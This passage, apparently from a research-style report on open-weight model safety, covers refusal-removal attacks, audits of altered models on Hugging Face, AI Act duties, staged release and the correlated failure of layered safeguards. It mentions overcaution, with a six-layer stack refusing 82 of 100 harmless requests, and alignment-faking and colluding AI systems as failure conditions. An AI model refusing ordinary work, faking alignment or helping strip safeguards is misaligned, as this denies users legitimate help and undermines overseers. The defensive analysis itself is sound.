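Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, not per person, so one user who starts a fresh machine every day can add hundreds of downloads, while another may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. In Sokhansanj's data, 837 repositories had no download count.

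The most important omission from surveys of public models is private copies. A person who removes a model's refusals in order to commit a crime has no reason to upload the result, and neither the developer nor the hub can see what happens on that person's computer. These surveys therefore measure how easy it is to get an altered model without making one, but provide very little information about how many people misuse altered models. An audit that finds no altered copies of a model is also weak evidence that its safeguards are strong, because the model may be unpopular.

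### What a bad finding can change

Whatever an audit finds, existing copies of the model will stay in use. The auditor can still warn a copy's users, ask the hub to remove it, or give the developer a reason to change or delay the next release. If there is evidence of a crime, the auditor can go to the police.

Warnings are probably most valuable when a popular derivative has lost its refusals by accident. Its users weren't looking for an unsafe model, so many of them would install a corrected version if somebody told them about it. People who chose a model because it doesn't refuse will ignore such a warning.

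For the next release, the developer should look at how people removed the safeguards. By early 2026, the automated tool accounted for 54% of new altered models in the 10a Labs data. It suppresses the refusal direction and does not use fine-tuning. Adding only TAR or SEAM would therefore protect the next model mainly against fine-tuning, which is now the less common attack. The stress test before release should include the methods that auditors keep finding in public copies.

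An audit can also justify delaying the release of the next model's weights. If altered copies of the current model already give people substantial help with something dangerous, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably give them more. In that case, the developer should withhold the new weights until the safeguards improve, or offer the new model only through a hosted service.

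### Hugging Face's removals

Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the site's rules as of August 2026. The restricted content includes anything "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as ConductAtlas quotes the policy. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body.

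In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Models from other creators that were openly marketed for cyberattacks were also still available. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

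The policy is hard to apply partly because the word "designed" is ambiguous. Removing refusals makes a model answer all sorts of requests, so it doesn't prove that the maker intended the model for attacks. The developer of the automated tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But this ambiguity can't explain why the site kept models whose descriptions offer them for hacking. In those cases the policy seems clear enough, and the problem is a lack of enforcement.

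Hugging Face can act quickly when a violation is clear. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model file with hidden code that would give an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the file within two days of the researchers' report. The violation was clear because nobody has a good reason to publish such a file as an ordinary model.

Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes is closer to its record on altered language models. In 2025 another hub, Civitai, banned models that imitate real people, and its users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models it was told about. A year later, a European watchdog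 tested nine leading image tools on the site and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

The move from Civitai also shows why an auditor has to follow up after a removal. In another case, reported by 10a Labs, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey, but copies of those models remained elsewhere. An auditor can find exact duplicates by a file's digital fingerprint, but needs a test of origin if someone has compressed the model again.

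A ban on every model without refusals would be simpler to enforce, but it would also block legitimate uses. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and NPR was told that police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Refusals also hindered Hugging Face in 2026, when OpenAI models broke into its systems during a test. According to ThreatDown, a commercial model refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face's security team used an open-weight model instead. A sensible compromise would be to remove models that their makers advertise for crime and require identification to download the most capable of the others. The identification rule would need enforcement too, since Sokhansanj notes that people can often avoid a developer's access checks by downloading the same model from someone else's page.

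### Who is responsible

Several people or organizations may have handled a model before it causes harm: the original developer, the person who altered it, someone who compressed it, the hub that hosted it, and a company that built a product on it. In the European Union, the AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who is normally the original developer.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties as a provider are limited to the modification. Removing safeguards takes far less computing power. Even the heavy fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 1/600 of the threshold amount, and editing out the refusal direction takes even less. The amount of computation a change requires has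 almost nothing to do with how dangerous the change is. The guidelines aren't binding and the Commission can revise them, so anyone relying on the threshold should check the current version.

The original developer's duties after release depend on the size of the model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, even if the weights are open. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to monitoring their models once they are on the market. These extra duties don't apply to smaller open-weight models, which account for most of the models people alter.

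The person who removes the safeguards usually has no duties as a provider, and the developer who does have them can't recall the weights. Anyone who commits a crime with an altered model is still liable under ordinary criminal law, but that doesn't help prevent the crime. In practice, only model hubs can act on a copy after release. It would make sense for developers to agree with the main hubs before release on who will test derivatives, who will receive the reports, and how quickly they will respond.

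### Releasing in stages

An audit matters more if its results arrive before the weights are public. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and stops if something goes wrong:

1. Offer the model through a hosted service, including fine-tuning, and audit what customers make.
2. Give the weights to a small group of vetted testers, with a different watermark in each copy.
3. Publish the weights if the results meet conditions set in advance.

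Each stage must last long enough for the developer to find a problem, confirm it, repair the model and retest it. If that takes ten weeks and the stage lasts four, the audit's findings will come after the decision they were meant to inform.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning this way should avoid restricting the training data, because the aim is to see what people will do once the weights are open. They expect that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data, but this seems optimistic, because a customer planning a crime would still want to hide the evidence from the developer. The developer can still learn a lot from ordinary customers, especially about which kinds of benign fine-tuning weaken the safeguards. It should still audit the resulting models so that nobody gets to use the dangerous ones.

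A developer can also split a model so that the user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest, which lets the developer cut off access. This is slow because the two machines have to communicate for every token, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved machines, which few users have. Encryption that lets a model compute on scrambled inputs currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are far too small to be useful here. For now, hosted access and a small group of testers are the practical choices.

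Vetted testers can leak weights, and a watermark only helps identify who leaked them afterwards. The developer should therefore finish the stress tests before giving weights to anyone outside. Testers are useful mainly because they will try things the developer didn't think of, such as compressing the model in an unusual way or merging it with another. If one of these routine changes removes the refusals, the developer can still repair the model before millions of people download it.

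## Judging whether the layers add up

A developer who has followed the earlier steps may have four layers: knowledge removal, refusal training, a tamper-resistant objective and audits. Any of them can fail, and how much protection they provide together depends largely on whether they fail against the same attacks.

### The arithmetic

The chance that an attack gets past three layers is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 failed) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed)

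The vertical bar means "given that". If the layers are independent, each keeps its usual failure rate even after the others have failed. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of attacks. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three layers in 5% of attempts, and that they are independent in the other 95%:

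0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

About 50 times as many attacks get through, nearly all because of the common cause. Improving each layer to stop 99% of the other attacks instead of 90% would hardly help, because the total share getting through would still be 5.0%. Halving the share that gets through because of the common cause would roughly halve the total.

Engineers have good reason to doubt that similar protections fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs written separately by different people to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial overlap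 in failures. Even so, systems that combined several such programs were much more reliable on average than a single program, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2004) in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*.

Littlewood and Strigini write the chance that two defences both fail as

P(A and B fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the two defences tend to be weak against the same attacks, and negative if one is strong where the other is weak. In the invented example below, fine-tuning attacks and prompt attacks are equally common, and the layers fail independently within each type.

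| | Fails against fine-tuning | Fails against prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Layer B | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Layer C | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| A and B together | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| A and C together | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Multiplying the averages wrongly predicts 25% for both pairs. The average is also misleading because attackers choose their method. Against A and B they would use fine-tuning and succeed 81% of the time, almost as often as against A alone. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack.

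### Fine-tuning as a common cause

Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant objectives all work by changing the same weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. The attacker doesn't need to know which weights each safeguard depends on. If the training examples are detailed answers to dangerous questions, each step trains the model both to comply and to recall the facts that unlearning suppressed.

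Refusal training and unlearning also share a weakness, since both usually leave the knowledge they target in the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier study that found unlearning not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge. In a model treated with RMU, a 2024 unlearning method, fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities.

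Some indirect statistical evidence also points to common weaknesses. When Che and colleagues tested their 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. In a separate test of nine versions, mostly trained to refuse, three patterns accounted for 96%, though a few patterns would explain much of the variation among so few models anyway. The strongest pattern among the 65 models separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from all the others, so prompt attacks and fine-tuning may exploit different weaknesses. Each test measured either knowledge or refusal, so the results don't show how often both kinds of safeguard fail in the same model.

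A common cause also changes what an attack costs. If the attacker has to defeat each layer separately, the costs add up:

C(stack) = C₁ + C₂ + C₃

If one training run defeats them all, the cost is closer to that of the most expensive layer:

C(stack) ≈ max(C₁, C₂, C₃)

Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about computer servers. Guessing a separate password for each of N servers takes about N times the effort of guessing one, but an attacker who finds a flaw that all the servers share can break into all of them with hardly more effort than breaking into one.

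Suppose it takes 100 steps of fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals and 300 to restore its dangerous knowledge. Doing both would take between 300 and 400 steps, and probably nearer 300 if the same examples work for both. If a tamper-resistant objective made each task take five times as many steps, the attacker would need between 1,500 and 2,000 steps.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the benefit of adding a second layer varied widely. Adding RMU to a filter increased the effort needed for the attack by only about half, while adding suppression during pretraining increased it about 20-fold. The effort needed to defeat a stack therefore isn't always close to that for the layer that is hardest to defeat, even when all the safeguards act on the same weights.

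Even a full sum may be too small to matter. Three layers that each cost $10 to remove would cost $30 together.

### Layers that cover different threats

The best argument for combining safeguards is that they can protect against different threats. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designing each layer to be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Layers A and C in the example complement each other in this way, and their combined failure rate is 9%, well below the 25% expected if they failed independently. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* likewise shows that deliberately different systems can in theory do better than independent ones.

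Filtering and circuit breaking are the clearest example of layers adding up among safeguards for released models. O'Brien and colleagues found that each covered a threat that the other didn't, but that the two together failed when attackers combined those threats.

Safeguards that look different may still fail on the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna, a 2023 model. The safeguards included a filter for unlikely text, a separate model that classified prompts and answers, and two classifiers that read Vicuna's activations. The separate model provided nearly all the protection. It let 3.0% of attacks succeed on its own, compared with 2.3% for all seven together, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

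Without that model, attacks on the remaining six layers together succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best single layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% by counting the requests on which every layer failed when attacked separately, so the combined layers achieved less than half of the expected improvement. The six-layer stack also refused 82 of 100 harmless requests, while Vicuna alone refused 8.

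Most of these safeguards are outside the model, where a user with the weights can delete them, so the percentages don't apply to unlearning or tamper resistance. But they show that testing layers separately can overstate how well the full stack protects against misuse and understate how much it hinders honest users.

### Comparing failure modes on paper

A developer can look for common causes of failure before training anything. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) did this for seven alignment techniques, which are ways to make an AI system behave as people intend. They point out that ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

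Dung and Mai listed seven general conditions that might make a technique fail, including sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that pretend to be aligned, collusion between systems, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training. They then judged from the literature which conditions threatened each technique.

Three widely used or easily adopted techniques shared most of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai judged that training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. They judged that training on another AI's ratings and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor were both vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, made a more promising pair with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations. Together they covered every condition except dangerous generalisation.

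Dung and Mai's method can suggest which safeguards are likely to fail together and which new layer might fill a gap. It can't show how often safeguards fail or what resources an attack takes, because every entry is a judgement. They call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. They also focus mainly on AI systems that cause harm themselves, not on people who tamper with released weights. Unlearning, tamper-resistant objectives and audits aren't among the seven techniques, though circuit breaking appears as a form of representation engineering.

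The same method is easy to apply to released models, where some measurements exist. This table summarises the evidence from earlier sections very roughly:

| Safeguard | Jailbreak prompts | Benign fine-tuning | Malicious fine-tuning | Answer supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Mostly holds | Holds | Can hold if attack data is scarce | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
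| Refusal training | Partly holds | Often fails | Fails | Partly holds |
| Tamper-resistant objective | Not its purpose | Sometimes holds | Delays failure | Not its purpose |

Only filtering has much chance of holding against malicious fine-tuning, so a company that can't filter can at best reduce that risk with its other layers. The table looks more reassuring for a developer who can filter, since at least one safeguard offers protection in every column. But each column covers only one threat, so a developer using such a table should add columns for the most plausible combinations, such as fine-tuning followed by supplied answers.

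### Audits detect, and only sometimes prevent

An audit doesn't make a model harder to alter. It prevents harm only if someone can act on the result before anyone uses the model. On a hosted service the provider can, so

P(harmful version reaches a user) = P(training safeguards fail) × P(audit misses it | they failed)

The best-documented auditing agent missed about 44% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. This figure can serve as the second factor because the test included only attacks that had already defeated the model's safeguards. If those safeguards failed in half of all attempts, an audit with this miss rate would reduce the share of attempts that reach a user from 50% to 22%. The agent might miss more attacks on models with other safeguards, because the attacks that defeat them may be harder to detect.

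With open weights, the audit usually starts after people have begun using the altered model. The following timeline compares the two cases using invented dates and numbers, and assumes the altered open-weight model gets 100 downloads a day.

| Day | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends and the provider starts an audit | Someone uploads the altered model |
| 1 | The audit flags the model and the provider blocks it | 100 people have downloaded it |
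| 20 | Nobody has used it | An auditor finds and tests it, after 2,000 downloads |
| 30 | Nobody has used it | The hub removes the page, after 3,000 downloads |
| 180 | The provider has improved its checks | The developer uses the finding in its next release |

In the open-weight case, the 3,000 existing copies keep working after day 30. If the page would otherwise have stayed up for a year, the audit prevents at most 33,500 further downloads, and fewer if people find the model elsewhere. If the person who altered the model never uploads it, the audit prevents nothing.

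A late discovery is also more useful on a hosted service. If the first audit misses the harmful version and the provider finds it on day 30, the provider can stop all use that day, which an open-weight developer can't do.

### An experiment with all eight combinations

Researchers could measure what each training safeguard contributes by training one model for each combination of knowledge removal (K), refusal training (R) and a tamper-resistant objective (T). This takes eight models, including one with none of the three. The four-model test described earlier shows what each layer adds to the full stack. Testing all eight would also show which layers overlap and which strengthen each other.

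1. Train three copies of each model with different random seeds. When a model lacks a layer, give it a similar amount of ordinary training instead, so that extra training alone doesn't explain the differences.
2. Write test requests that need both compliance and the removed knowledge. StrongREJECT requests don't need rare knowledge, and multiple-choice questions from WMDP reveal little about refusal. Harmless proxy questions with full written answers could test both.
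3. Use the same attacks and budgets on every model, but let the attackers know its safeguards and choose the best settings against it. Include attacks that combine several methods.
4. After each attack, record for every request whether the model complied and whether its answer was correct. Record the model's general capability too. Keeping these results together shows whether refusal and knowledge removal failed in the same run.

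Even this joint record needs to be compared with results from the model with no safeguards, because some requests are easier for attackers, which can make unrelated safeguards seem to share a weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on undefended Vicuna, the runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the separate classifier model, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

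Repeating an attack also matters. Alotaibi and Ahmed got an apparently clear result from two runs on Llama 2, another 2023 model, but a third run overturned it.

### Reading an interaction

Let F be the success rate of the strongest attack at a fixed budget, with F₀ for the model with no safeguards. If knowledge removal and refusal training each reduce success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, then

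F_KR = F_K × F_R / F₀

Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time with no safeguards and 60% with either of two safeguards alone. If each safeguard reduces the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the predicted rate with both is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 40%. A result above or below this prediction is an interaction.

| Measured success against both | What it means |
|---|---|
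| Clearly below 40% | The layers strengthen each other |
| About 40% | No interaction |
| Between 40% and 60% | They overlap, but are better together than either alone |
| 60% or more | The second layer adds nothing |

A good tamper-resistant objective (T) should do little by itself and much more when it has other safeguards to protect. Suppose attack success stays at 90% with T alone, but adding T to the other two layers lowers it from 58% to 20%. The formula predicts no improvement from adding T, so the whole improvement comes from T's interaction with the other layers, which a test of T alone would have missed.

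These readings depend on the attack budget. Almost every attack may fail with very little training and succeed with enough, so any interaction between the layers can disappear at both extremes. Researchers should test several budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and find the smallest at which attacks succeed on half of the requests. If the budget needed against two layers together is close to the larger of the budgets needed against each alone, one attack is probably defeating both.

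### What the experiment would cost

Eight combinations with three copies each require 24 finished models. If knowledge removal means unlearning, they can all start from one pretrained model. If it means filtering, the researchers need two, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Pretraining a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost about $75,000, at the speed and price of the attacks on protein models described earlier. But O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds, so researchers could start from those and add instruction training.

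The attacks could follow the TamperBench search, with 360 trials on one copy of each combination. These 2,880 short runs would cost roughly $7,000 to $25,000 in total. The researchers could then run the three strongest attacks five times on each of the 24 models, for 10,000 steps each time. These 360 long runs would cost another $18,000 to $61,000 at the *Deep Ignorance* prices.

The total is therefore about $25,000 to $86,000, excluding the cost of grading the answers and training the 24 models. The 12 models with a tamper-resistant objective would probably be the most expensive to train. The biology version of TAR, for example, simulated 64 attack steps for each of 750 updates, or 48,000 steps in total.

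A large developer and some research groups can afford this. However, results from models with 7 billion weights may not hold for much larger ones. Casper and colleagues also note that testing every possible tampering attack would take far too much computation. Researchers should therefore keep all 24 models, so they can test new attacks without training the models again.
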